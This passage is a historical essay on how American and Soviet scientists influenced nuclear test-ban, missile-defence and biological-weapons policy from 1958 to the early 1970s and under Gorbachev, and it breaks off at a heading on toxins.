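The experts' estimates for underground explosions rested largely on one small American test, Rainier. In October 1958 the United States exploded several more devices underground in the Hardtack II series, and the tremors were weaker than the experts had assumed. A revised analysis lowered Rainier's magnitude from 4.25 to 4.1. Because weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones, this correction greatly increased the number of natural tremors that could be mistaken for a test. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records that Fisk told officials the new data were considerably more reliable than the old. PSAC published the finding in January 1959. The Soviet negotiators insisted on keeping to the report both sides had signed.

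Then Albert Latter, Richard's brother, worked out how a country might cheat. If it set off a bomb in the middle of a large enough underground cavity, the blast would be too weak at the walls to crush the rock, and the tremor might shrink by a factor of several hundred. Bethe had presented a paper at Geneva arguing that nobody could muffle an explosion this way. He now accepted that Latter was right, even though he wanted a test ban and the theory made one harder to get. Haas would expect a member of an epistemic community to accept such a finding, though Bethe went on supporting a ban.

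PSAC had its own weaknesses. Neither the committee nor Bethe's working group included a seismologist, and PSAC did not gain one until 1962. Jacobson and Stein suspect that the president's advisers let their hopes for a more orderly world influence their technical judgement in 1958, but they do not think the Geneva report was bad science, because later experiments removed much of the case against it.

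The Atomic Energy Commission was the most doubtful about a ban, followed by the Defense Department, while the State Department and PSAC leaned in favour. More technical study was one of the few things all of them could accept. In 1960 the Western powers proposed allowing underground tests that produced tremors below magnitude 4.75. A summit that might have settled the remaining terms collapsed that May, after the Soviets shot down an American spy plane. The Soviets resumed testing in September 1961.

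President John Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, and his negotiator, Arthur Dean, persuaded him to drop the threshold in 1962. They expected endless quarrels about whether a tremor had been above it, and under the existing proposals inspectors could not have investigated tremors below it. After that, the dispute was mostly about how many inspections each country would have to accept each year. In 1961 the United States wanted as many as 20 and the Soviet Union offered three. Moscow later withdrew its offer, saying that each side's own instruments were enough and that inspectors would be spies. Khrushchev offered two or three again in December 1962. The Americans came down to seven, and neither side moved further.

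Seismologists could estimate how many tremors would remain unexplained each year, and how likely seven visits or three were to expose a hidden test. They could not say what chance of exposure would deter Khrushchev or satisfy American senators. The CIA's member had raised the question of deterrence in 1958, and more data could not settle it. The two sides were also further apart than the difference between seven visits and three. Jacobson and Stein seriously doubt that the Senate would have approved the full ban Kennedy was proposing, even if the Soviets had accepted his terms.

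### The treaty of 1963

The two governments were willing to rely on their own instruments instead of inspectors to monitor tests in the air, under water and in space, but they could not agree to do so underground. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* reported that the existing American network had a 90 to 100 per cent chance of detecting an underground explosion of ten kilotons or more, but could not identify it as nuclear. *Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 21* told Kennedy's disarmament adviser much the same in 1961.

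Senator Albert Gore had suggested in November 1958 that the United States settle for a partial ban, but the government made no serious proposal for one until August 1962. In July 1963 the American negotiators still went to Moscow with instructions to try for a complete ban first. They came back with the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which had no control posts or inspectors, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. Fallout from American and Soviet tests largely ended, but the weapons programmes did not slow much, and both countries conducted more tests after 1963 than before.

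The two governments might have signed this treaty by 1963 even without the scientists. Kennedy wanted an agreement more than Eisenhower had and took more political risks to get one, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments. A ban on tests in the air did not need the Geneva network. But the fallout researchers had made such a ban worth having for its own sake, and PSAC had helped to start the negotiations in 1958, when Eisenhower's other scientific advisers mostly opposed them. The scientists probably brought the treaty forward and helped to determine which tests it covered, but they could not get the complete ban most of them wanted.

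The Geneva talks also gave scientists a more permanent place in arms control. PSAC had seen how badly prepared the United States was, and in 1959 it asked for sustained technical study of arms agreements. Killian pressed the same view on the State Department in *Letter From Killian to Herter*. In September 1961 the government created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The agency had its own scientific advisers, and its director sat on the committee that settled test ban policy.

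### The case against missile defence

PSAC had begun studying missile defence within weeks of its creation. A panel under Wiesner pointed out in May 1958 that decoys would be a problem. According to the President's Science Advisory Committee, the panel advised in February 1959 that dispersing, hardening and concealing American forces would be cheaper and more certain than shooting down missiles, at least until 1965. Eisenhower and Kennedy both declined to deploy the Army's first interceptor.

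In January 1967 President Lyndon Johnson asked the past and present White House science advisers and Pentagon research directors whether a defence of the population against Soviet missiles would work and whether he should build one. Herbert York, who was there, later recalled that they all said no. But the Joint Chiefs and leading members of Congress wanted a defence, and an election was coming. In September Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, announced a "thin" system called Sentinel, meant to stop the few missiles that China might soon have. In the same speech he explained why a defence against the Soviet Union would fail.

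Advice from inside the government had kept the system small but had not prevented it. In March 1968 Bethe and Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM who had served on PSAC, published their objections in *Scientific American*. Above the atmosphere no air slows a light object, so a balloon and a warhead follow the same path. The defender has to shoot at both or wait until the air separates them, and by then each interceptor battery can protect only a small area. An attacker could also scatter clouds of metal wire, or explode a warhead high up so that the ionised air blinded the defending radars for several minutes. These measures cost much less than the defence, and Garwin and Bethe expected China to have them eventually. They also thought that Soviet planners would fear a larger American system and build more missiles to overwhelm it.

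The Army had planned Sentinel sites near Boston, Chicago, Seattle and other cities. Physicists from Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, helped explain to their neighbours that the interceptors would carry nuclear warheads. Many residents cared more about having a nuclear weapon nearby than about the arms race, but their senators listened to them. In March 1969 President Richard Nixon renamed the system Safeguard and moved its first sites to missile fields in Montana and North Dakota, where it would protect American missiles instead of cities.

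The move weakened one of the scientists' arguments, because a missile in a concrete silo is easier to defend than a city. Their opponents also had experts. George Rathjens, a former Pentagon scientist who opposed Safeguard, calculated that about a quarter of America's Minuteman missiles would survive a Soviet attack without it. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist known for his work at the RAND Corporation, a research institute working largely for the Air Force, supported Safeguard and put the figure at about 5 per cent. In 1971 a committee of the Operations Research Society of America sided largely with Wohlstetter on the analysis. Officials were not always careful either. David Packard, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, told a Senate hearing that he had consulted the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky about Safeguard, but Panofsky then testified that they had met by chance at an airport.

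On 6 August 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50 on an amendment to stop Safeguard, President Nixon's missile defence system. The tie was enough to defeat the amendment, and Vice President Spiro Agnew also voted against it. Nixon kept the system, but after such a close vote he could not count on Congress to pay for a much larger one.

In May 1972 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each country two missile defence sites with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. Lamberth and Scharre note in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that each side relied on its own intelligence to verify the treaty. This was practical because a missile defence needs very large radars, which take years to build and which satellites can photograph, so the two countries did not have to agree on a number of inspections.

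### How much the experts explain

Soviet leaders also had to change their minds, and Soviet scientists played a part in that. On the American side, Adler gives the experts most of the credit. He describes a national epistemic community of physicists, economists and strategists, many of them from PSAC, RAND, Harvard and MIT. Before the late 1950s, most people who wanted to limit weapons hoped to abolish them. Members of this community expected nuclear weapons to stay and asked how to make war less likely. They concluded that each side was safer if the other could still retaliate after a surprise attack, since neither would then gain by striking first or need to fire in haste. This meant that defending one's own cities could be dangerous, an idea many officers and politicians found absurd.

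Adler compares the spread of this idea to evolution. The experts produced several competing theories, the American government chose one to negotiate from, Soviet officials came to share enough of it for an agreement, and the 1972 treaty formalised it. He argues that leaders depended on theory because nobody had experience of nuclear war. Some of the experts had also changed their minds. Wiesner wrote that he turned to disarmament after directing the staff of a 1957 civil defence study, which convinced him that the government could not protect the population.

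The political scientist Steve Weber offered a rival explanation, which Adler discusses. Weber argued that nuclear weapons had made the United States and the Soviet Union joint custodians of the international system, which gave them a reason to cooperate whatever their advisers believed. His account helps to explain why both governments wanted some agreement, but it is weaker at explaining why they chose to limit defences, which most people would regard as the harmless part of an arsenal. Others give more weight to the public. Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, returned to his earlier research on how protest movements affected arms control, and Adler himself accepts that the peace movement sometimes helped the experts. Supporters of Safeguard argued that Moscow agreed to limits only because Nixon had a working programme to trade away.

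The community was also less united than the idea of a shared doctrine suggests. Wohlstetter had done as much as anyone to make strategists worry about surprise attack, and he used that worry to argue for Safeguard. In Adler's view, such factions were held together by their opposition to people who thought a nuclear war could be won.

Missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target, offer a rough comparison with Safeguard. In June 1969 Rathjens and Jack Ruina, another former Pentagon scientist, urged Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, to seek a halt to tests of these missiles. Many of the experts who opposed Safeguard thought them equally dangerous. The United States deployed them in 1970, and the 1972 treaty did not limit them. They required no new installations near suburbs, the armed services wanted them, and satellites could not count the warheads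 under a nose cone. The experts' theory applied to both weapons, so it cannot alone explain why the governments limited only one of them. Expert argument seems to have also needed support from voters, doubts about whether the weapon worked, and an easy means of verification.

### The end of PSAC and of the treaty

PSAC lost its place in the White House soon after the treaty. Several of its former members had campaigned against Safeguard. In 1970 Garwin, who had rejoined the committee, testified to Congress against the supersonic airliner Nixon wanted to build, after leading a confidential review of it for the White House. He believed his advice belonged to the president but that he was free to speak from public information. Nixon's staff considered this disloyal. Congress cut off money for the airliner in 1971, and in January 1973, just after his second inauguration, Nixon abolished the committee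 and the post of science adviser. Nobody could stop him, because PSAC had existed only by the president's choice. Congress created a new White House science office in 1976, but its directors rarely had as much access to the president as Killian had.

The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal, saying that the Cold War was over and that the country needed protection from hostile states with a few missiles. Garwin and other physicists had warned the year before that such states could still defeat a defence with decoys. The Senate had approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2, but Bush did not seek its approval to withdraw, and a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit by 32 members of the House. The treaty ended on 13 June 2002. Washington and Moscow continued to limit their long-range nuclear weapons until February 2026,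 when the last of those agreements expired without a successor (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026, *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*).

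## Soviet scientists and arms control under Khrushchev, Brezhnev and Gorbachev

The American scientists who wanted to ban nuclear tests or limit missile defences also needed Moscow's agreement. A few men at the top of the Communist Party made the Soviet Union's nuclear decisions, and no legislature, court or newspaper could force them to reconsider. Comparing Nikita Khrushchev's rule in 1958 with Mikhail Gorbachev's in 1987 helps show whether this centralization simply excluded scientists or made their influence depend on the ruler. If it simply excluded them, they should have been about equally powerless under both leaders. The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet economy and American policy also changed.

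### Khrushchev and the bomb designers

Igor Kurchatov had directed the Soviet atomic bomb project since the war. In 1957 he asked Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, to write an article denouncing a new American "clean" bomb that would leave less radioactive debris. Sakharov treated the article as more than propaganda, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. He calculated that even a clean one-megaton explosion would produce enough radioactive carbon to kill 6,600 people over the next 8,000 years. His reasoning applied equally to Soviet bombs, which most of his colleagues considered practically safe to test.

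When the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in March 1958, it warned in a statement (Wilson Center Digital Archive) that it would not feel bound if others continued. The United States and Britain tested through the summer, and Khrushchev decided to resume. Sakharov drew up an alternative, which he described in a memoir passage reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Both Russia and the US need simulation* (2023). He wanted the government to wait at least a year and redesign the bombs due for testing so that the military could deploy them untested. He also wanted it to drop the rule that no weapon could enter service without a test, and to invest in computers and small-scale experiments.

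In September Sakharov took these proposals to Kurchatov, whom he considered the only person with any chance of influencing Khrushchev. Kurchatov agreed and, although ill, flew to Yalta, where Khrushchev was on holiday. Khrushchev refused, and the tests went ahead that autumn. Sakharov later heard that Kurchatov never regained Khrushchev's trust.

Kurchatov therefore had access to Khrushchev, the one man who could stop the tests, but could not persuade him to do so. Khrushchev also had a military reason to refuse. Eisenhower's science advisers had concluded that April that a halt would preserve the American technical lead.

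On 10 July 1961 Khrushchev told a special meeting at the Kremlin that the Soviet Union would end its pause in nuclear testing. Only Sakharov openly objected. He argued that new tests would achieve little technically and would damage international security. Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the others, saying that he, Khrushchev, would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov, as sakharov.space's *Responsibility of the Scientist* recounts. In September Khrushchev defended the tests to the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, as an answer to Western threats, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (1961). Sakharov obeyed and helped to prepare the most powerful bomb ever exploded, a 50-megaton device tested on 30 October.

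A year later, when two rival laboratories had designed almost identical warheads, Sakharov tried to prevent the test of the second. The dispute had nothing to do with foreign policy, but he still lost. Officials secretly brought the test forward so that he could not interfere.

Both of these histories credit Sakharov with persuading the leadership to accept the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, and sakharov.space presents his intervention as the breakthrough. Others at the weapons laboratory were also concerned about testing, as Viktor Adamskii, a physicist there, described in *Dear Mr. Krushchev*. The physicists may have helped Khrushchev see the appeal of a partial ban, but Washington had already proposed one, and it let him continue testing underground. He had much less to give up than in 1958 or 1961, when the physicists had asked him to cancel tests he wanted.

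Khrushchev did not dismiss Sakharov for objecting. Even after their clashes, he called him "a moral crystal among scientists", according to the American Institute of Physics' *More on Sakharov's World as a Weapons Maker*.

### Brezhnev and missile defence

At a meeting in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, President Johnson and Robert McNamara tried to convince the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences would lead both countries to build more missiles. Kosygin thought it perverse to begin by limiting weapons that saved lives, and the Soviet Union was already building interceptors around Moscow. Yet less than five years later Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty.

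American scientists had made McNamara's argument to Soviet colleagues in 1964 and proposed a treaty, the physicist Frank von Hippel writes in *Arms Control Physics*. He writes that Lev Artsimovich, head of the Soviet nuclear fusion programme, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Academy of Sciences, helped persuade their government. The talks continued at the Pugwash conferences and in a smaller Soviet-American study group. Jeremy Stone, later the director of the Federation of American Scientists, travelled to Moscow five times in the late 1960s to argue for a treaty, according to von Hippel (2013).

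In 1983 a group of Soviet scientists wrote to the federation that American physicists had played key roles in convincing senior Soviet physicists. The letter supports von Hippel's account from the Soviet side, though the scientists were also seeking the Americans' help. It is harder to establish that the senior physicists then convinced Brezhnev. In a 1972 draft report on Pugwash, which Evangelista found, Millionshchikov also claimed the ABM Treaty as one of Pugwash's results, but the report is no stronger as evidence for that claim than for his claims about the other agreements he listed. Kosygin still rejected the Americans' case at Glassboro, three years after they first made it.

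By 1972 the Soviet leadership also had financial and military reasons to sign the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Decoys and multiple warheads could overwhelm the interceptors around Moscow. The American Safeguard system raised the prospect of a race in radars and computers against a richer country with better electronics. The Soviet missile force had grown to roughly the size of the American one, and a large American defence would have reduced its value. The treaty prevented such a defence while letting the Soviet Union keep its interceptors around Moscow.

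Brezhnev could have signed for these reasons without accepting that defending a city was dangerous. The scientists gave officials a way to understand defence as part of the arms race, and probably made negotiation easier, but Brezhnev might well have accepted similar limits without them. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, take up Evangelista's description of the Cold War as a "crowded stage". Here, so many actors wanted the same result that the effect of any one is hard to isolate.

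### The punishment of Sakharov

A month after Glassboro, Sakharov wrote privately to the party leadership in favour of a mutual halt to missile defences and asked to publish an article on the subject. The leadership refused permission. In 1968, without asking, he circulated a long essay on nuclear war, coexistence and intellectual freedom. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, had the scientific director of Sakharov's laboratory ask him to withdraw it. In the memoir extract *Sakharov: Years In Exile*, Sakharov recalls replying that it was too late and that the contents reflected his beliefs. The essay appeared abroad that July, and the authorities barred him from secret work (Sakharov, 1981).

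From 1970 Sakharov worked mainly for human rights. Andropov sent the party's Central Committee a series of reports on him, and the titles listed by the Stalin Digital Archive mention proposals on how to handle him and his contacts with American officials. In January 1980, after he denounced the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the government exiled him to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners.

The leadership tolerated Sakharov's private letter and did not exile him for his advice on missile defence. But his exile removed from the arms debate a man who understood the weapons and would contradict the official position in public. The United States had also taken away Robert Oppenheimer's clearance, but other American physicists could still go to Congress and the newspapers. Soviet scientists who lost their access had no comparable outlet.

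### How Velikhov and Sagdeev reached Gorbachev

In March 1983, President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan for a largely space-based missile defence. The Soviet leadership had been considering similar schemes and had asked Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and expert on high-powered lasers, to help review them. The reviews exposed serious weaknesses. Velikhov was also a vice president of the Academy of Sciences, and after Reagan's speech he organised a committee of Soviet scientists to work with Western colleagues.

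Roald Sagdeev, the director of the academy's Space Research Institute, became one of his deputies. In 1984 he and Andrei Kokoshin, an engineer turned military historian, led a study that recommended an "asymmetric response" to SDI. The Soviet Union would develop countermeasures instead of copying the American system. The study expected countermeasures to be more effective and much cheaper. Richard Garwin, who had opposed earlier American missile defences, helped the Soviet scientists understand the weaknesses of the new ones, including the vulnerability of large laser stations in orbit.

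Velikhov gained access to Gorbachev partly by luck. In December 1984 the Central Committee invited him to accompany Gorbachev, then a rising member of the leadership, on a trip to Britain, according to von Hippel and colleagues. Velikhov became a close adviser, and three months later Gorbachev was General Secretary. The Americans who had been meeting Velikhov since 1983 had never heard of Gorbachev, von Hippel recalls in *Citizen Scientist* (von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2019). They hoped the Soviet scientists they met were influential but did not know whether they were.

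Velikhov and Sagdeev both advised Gorbachev on missile defence. In September 1985 Gorbachev called such systems "sheer fantasy" in an interview with *Time*, and over the next two years his government phased out most of the equivalent Soviet programmes, according to von Hippel. The timing and content of the scientists' advice closely match this decision. Gorbachev was short of money and would also have welcomed a cheaper option, but he still needed someone to tell him that it would work.

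### The moratorium and the seismic stations

Gorbachev's halt to nuclear tests began on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. Nothing in the documents shows that the idea came from Velikhov or Sagdeev. Khrushchev's halt in 1958 was an obvious precedent, and the Center for Defense Information, a private American group, had proposed a worldwide test ban to Reagan in 1984. In April 1985 the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests* already gave the August date and the Soviet condition that the United States also stop testing.

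Reagan did not join Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear testing. His officials said that the Soviets had just finished a series of tests, that the United States needed to test new warheads and that nobody could verify a halt. Gorbachev had promised to stop testing only until the end of 1985, but he extended the moratorium several times. By the spring of 1986 he was under pressure at home to resume testing. In an analysis held by the Reagan Library, American officials noted that he was trying to reassure the Soviet military while announcing an extension.

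Velikhov's part in defending the moratorium is much better documented. At a conference in Copenhagen in October 1985, he suggested to von Hippel that a private group might check that the Soviet Union was not testing. The following May they held a workshop in Moscow for possible partners. Reagan's government was unlikely to let the US Geological Survey take part, and an international group of parliamentarians would go ahead only if the United States joined the moratorium. That left the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation represented by the physicist Thomas Cochran. On 28 May the NRDC and the Soviet academy agreed to set up three seismic stations around the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and three around the American one in Nevada. American foundations gave about $1 million.

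The American team began setting up the first station on 9 July. Velikhov later told von Hippel that hardliners in the Politburo, the party's highest committee, had objected so strongly that Gorbachev suggested dropping the project. Velikhov replied, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." The written record makes the episode look less improvised. The CPSU Central Committee's *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986), also dated 9 July, approved the stations, put Velikhov in charge and told the propaganda department to publicise them. It adopted a memorandum signed two weeks earlier by senior officials, including the ministers responsible for defence and for building nuclear weapons.

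Those ministers were still unenthusiastic, and the military strongly opposed the project. To satisfy the military, Velikhov and Cochran agreed to switch off the instruments if Soviet testing resumed, according to the papers Hoffman (2010) used for *The Glasnost tours*. Velikhov had the leader's backing and overcame the military's opposition, but he still had to bargain with it.

At first the instruments recorded earthquakes but no nuclear tests. In 1987 the Americans lowered better seismometers into boreholes about 100 metres deep, away from surface noise, and the two teams set off chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tonnes to test them. The stations recorded these clearly at 156 to 637 kilometres, according to *High-frequency seismic observation in Eastern Kazakhstan, USSR*. *Советско-американский проект по мониторингу подземных ядерных испытаний* (Amramina and Pilipenko, 2018), a Russian history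 of the project, reports that three stations 200 to 300 kilometres from a test site could reliably detect explosions of about 0.01 kilotons, roughly 1/1,500 the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

The experts of 1958 had struggled to tell small explosions from earthquakes. An explosion sends out relatively more energy at high frequencies, so a seismologist who filters out low frequencies can find a small blast even while a distant earthquake is shaking the instrument. Von Hippel showed Gorbachev an example in July 1986. Opponents of a ban still pointed to the theory that a large cavity would muffle an explosion about 200-fold or more. A cavity weakened the signal about 60-fold in an American experiment in 1966 and about 30-fold in a Soviet one in 1976.

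The project also helped to answer the Reagan administration's accusation that the Soviet Union had broken a treaty, signed in 1974, that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. The rock around Semipalatinsk weakens seismic waves less than the rock in Nevada does, so an explosion of the same size produces a seismic signal more than twice as large. After allowing for this difference, and after measurements of nuclear tests in both countries, specialists from both sides concluded that the Soviets had kept within the limit at Semipalatinsk. Soviet censors had been cutting articles on the alleged violations out of Western journals, including those that argued there had been none.

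Amramina and Pilipenko interviewed participants and concluded that most seismologists had already known these things. The project's value was political, because Gorbachev had let foreigners place instruments in the Soviet Union, whereas Khrushchev would not accept more than a few inspections a year. Congressman Edward Markey showed the first seismogram to the House of Representatives, which voted in August 1986 to halt all but the smallest nuclear tests if the Soviets did the same. Reagan's government was less open than Gorbachev's. That November the State Department refused to let Soviet seismologists into Nevada, so they had to choose sites there from material their American colleagues sent.

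Soviet testing resumed in February 1987. The scientists had probably helped Gorbachev extend the moratorium past his first deadline, although the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in April 1986 also made new tests harder to justify. They could not get the United States to join, and Gorbachev would not continue the moratorium alone. The United States kept testing until Congress forced a halt in 1992.

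### The missile treaty of 1987

At their summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing on deep cuts in nuclear weapons. Gorbachev insisted on a package in which all the cuts depended on limits to SDI. Reagan refused, and complained in *National Security Decision Directive 260* (Office of the Historian) that the package was meant to kill his programme.

That same month Sakharov wrote to Gorbachev from Gorky asking for an end to his exile. *Andrei Sakharov's Historic Letter to Mikhail Gorbachev* (Glezin, 2025) attributes Sakharov's release in December mainly to the new leadership's political will. On 11 February 1987 Sakharov met Stone and von Hippel at his Moscow apartment, where they agreed that the Soviet Union should ignore SDI and accept the cuts. The KGB recorded the conversation, and its chief sent Gorbachev a transcript. Someone, presumably Gorbachev,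 underlined parts of it, mostly facts about the balance of forces.

Sakharov made the same argument in public three days later, at an international forum that Velikhov organised. He predicted that SDI would fail and that the Soviet Union could overcome any defence at a much lower cost. In *Of Arms and Reforms*, Sakharov recalled that *Pravda*, the party newspaper, reported his criticism of SDI but left out his main points. Von Hippel noted in *Physics Today* that the leadership adopted Sakharov's position about two weeks after the speech. In December, Gorbachev and Reagan signed the treaty that abolished their countries' medium-range land-based missiles.

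The transcript shows that the argument reached Gorbachev, and its date is consistent with the argument having influenced him, but other people were giving him the same advice. Alexander Yakovlev, one of his closest political advisers, recommended separating the two issues in a memorandum of 25 February. According to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), American visitors, including Henry Kissinger, had also told Soviet officials that the package made progress impossible. Congress had confined SDI to research and development, which made it less threatening. Garwin and other American physicists had encouraged doubts about SDI in Congress, so they may have affected Gorbachev's decision as much through Washington as through Moscow. With so many people urging the change, he would probably have made it without Sakharov.

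Velikhov did not always get his way. That same February he proposed letting Americans visit Sary Shagan, a test range where the Pentagon claimed that the Soviets had laser weapons. The Central Committee's staff objected that visitors would see how old the equipment was, and the committee rejected the idea within a week. He finally took Americans there in 1989, and they found only low-powered lasers.

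### Economic decline and the evidence for influence

The strongest evidence in Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* is its long comparison of successive leaders, which includes years when scientists met and little happened. His interviews are weaker evidence, since participants in a success have reason to emphasize their own role. Velikhov is also an awkward example of influence from abroad because, although he knew the Americans well, he was a senior Soviet official whom the government had already consulted about lasers.

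A policy can also resemble a scientist's proposal without having resulted from it. In October 1987 von Hippel and three West European researchers wrote to Gorbachev urging deep and unequal cuts in tanks and other offensive forces. He replied that this was "very close to our understanding of the problem", and in December 1988 he announced that he would withdraw 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe. But Kokoshin and other Soviet analysts already favoured such a policy. Not all the new ideas came from scientists and reformers, either. Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* traces Gorbachev's plan to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000 to the General Staff of the armed forces.

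Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth would first explain Soviet restraint by the economy. Growth had been slowing for years, and the country could not easily afford another arms race. This is a strong explanation for why Moscow refused to copy SDI and generally wanted agreements with Washington. It is less convincing for the moratorium, which saved little money, and for the decision to let foreigners put seismometers near a secret test site. Those two decisions fit Risse-Kappen's argument in *Ideas do not float freely* about the limits of material explanations.

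The timing does not prove the scientists' influence either. Velikhov's committee had been at work since 1983 and the economy was in trouble before 1985, but policy changed once Gorbachev was in charge. Economic trouble may be part of the reason the party chose a reformer, and Gorbachev also had convictions of his own. In *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, Vladislav Zubok quotes him as saying that he knew the report on "nuclear winter", the prediction that smoke from burning cities would cool the planet, but that reading the scientists' conclusions was "quite a different matter" from having to sign the documents himself.

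## Biological weapons: American renunciation and Soviet expansion, 1969 to 1992

At the start of 1969 the United States and the Soviet Union both had programmes to make weapons from bacteria, viruses and toxins. The Soviet programme dated from 1928 and the American one from 1943. Many officers in both countries saw little use for such weapons now that they had nuclear ones. By the end of 1971 President Nixon had renounced the American programme and the Army was destroying its stocks, while Leonid Brezhnev's government had approved a huge expansion of the Soviet one. Both governments listened to biologists, who urged renunciation in the United States and expansion in the Soviet Union.

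### Meselson and Kissinger

Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist at Harvard, consulted for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in the summer of 1963. On a visit to Fort Detrick in Maryland, where the Army developed biological weapons, he asked a colonel why the Army was producing anthrax spores. The colonel said they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was the best reason not to make biological weapons, as he recalled in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*. Few countries could afford a nuclear arsenal, so the United States had nothing to gain from introducing a strategic weapon that anyone could buy. Like Eisenhower's science advisers in 1958, he was appealing to national interest.

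For several years Meselson could not get his argument to the president. The agency's director suggested that the White House look into the subject, but McGeorge Bundy, then national security adviser, answered that his staff was too busy. Meselson turned to outside pressure and helped organise a petition asking President Johnson to reinforce restraints on chemical and biological weapons. He planned to collect most of the names through the Federation of American Scientists and to tell the press about it. More than 5,000 scientists signed, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012), but Johnson did not change the policy.

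In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah after an aircraft sprayed nerve gas in a test. Nerve gas is a chemical weapon, but officials usually discussed chemical and biological weapons together, so the accident brought unwelcome attention to both. American forces were also using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, which drew criticism at home and abroad.

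Meselson's access improved when Nixon chose Henry Kissinger as national security adviser. The two men had eaten lunch in the same Harvard building for years, and Meselson belonged to Kissinger's arms control seminar. They ran into each other at Boston airport, where Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing" and Meselson offered to write him some papers. Meselson also gave Kissinger *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a deadly microbe from space. Kissinger's letter of thanks, dated 23 June 1969, is in the Meselson CBW Archive. Kissinger later told Meselson that he had passed the book to Nixon and that it had made a big impression.

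### The review of 1969

Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, prompted the government's review. On 30 April 1969 he asked Kissinger for an immediate study because he expected growing criticism of the two programmes, according to *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), a collection of declassified documents. Kissinger ordered the study on 28 May. PSAC, the White House science committee, was also studying the subject. That summer it recommended that the United States renounce offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it and destroy the stocks. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, endorsed these recommendations in an October memorandum to Kissinger.

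The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* records that Laird disliked the abbreviation CBW, for chemical and biological warfare, because it lumped together two separate programmes. On 30 October Kissinger's review group sent the draft decision paper back for changes. According to minutes held by the Nixon Library (2019), its members wanted the 11 issues sorted under three headings: biological warfare, chemical warfare, and how the Geneva Protocol applied to tear gas and herbicides. The protocol, signed in 1925, banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, but the United States had never ratified it. Separating the issues made it easier for Nixon to give up germ weapons without giving up nerve gas or the tear gas and herbicides that his forces were using in Vietnam.

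Before the National Security Council met on 18 November, Laird had decided that the country should keep biological research only for defence and to guard against technological surprise. State Department officials advised the secretary of state to support him. On 25 November Nixon renounced all biological weapons, including those meant only to make people ill, and ordered plans to destroy the stocks. He kept the chemical arsenal but promised not to use lethal or incapacitating chemicals first.

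Laird gave up little by making this concession because the armed services had little interest in the weapons. A commander needs to know how many aircraft to send, which depends on the dose that makes a person ill, and for most germs nobody knew that dose. The Army had determined it for tularemia, or rabbit fever, by infecting hundreds of Seventh-day Adventist volunteers and then treating them with antibiotics. Even so, Meselson said that, as far as he knew, the Air Force did not buy the tularemia weapon.

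Secret American field trials had shown that germ weapons could kill on a large scale, as the arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker pointed out in *Biological warfare*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. He thought it plausible that defence planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb" in hostile countries, and that Nixon was trying to mislead those countries into thinking such weapons were not worth the effort. Meselson had been making a similar argument since 1963. The United States already had thousands of nuclear warheads, so it would lose little by giving up germ weapons and might lose a great deal if others acquired them.

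Nixon would probably have made much the same decision without Meselson. Laird had asked for the review for political reasons, and the main departments had come to agree. Nixon also wanted credit for the decision, and the day after the announcement he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Johnson could not have achieved such a thing. The surviving documents do not show that Meselson made the difference in November 1969. Wampler writes that Meselson gave Kissinger studies showing the high risks and limited usefulness of biological weapons, but neither Kissinger nor Nixon mentions the decision in his memoirs. The two papers for Kissinger named in the Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Decisions 1969-1970* are about the Geneva Protocol and toxins.

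The decision is harder to imagine without any scientists. Critics such as Meselson had helped create the pressure that worried Laird, and PSAC had told Nixon that he could safely stop. Nixon could have renounced less, since his options included keeping incapacitating germs or continuing offensive research. But the scientists faced much weaker demand for these weapons than there had been for the hydrogen bomb in 1949.

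### The decision on toxins

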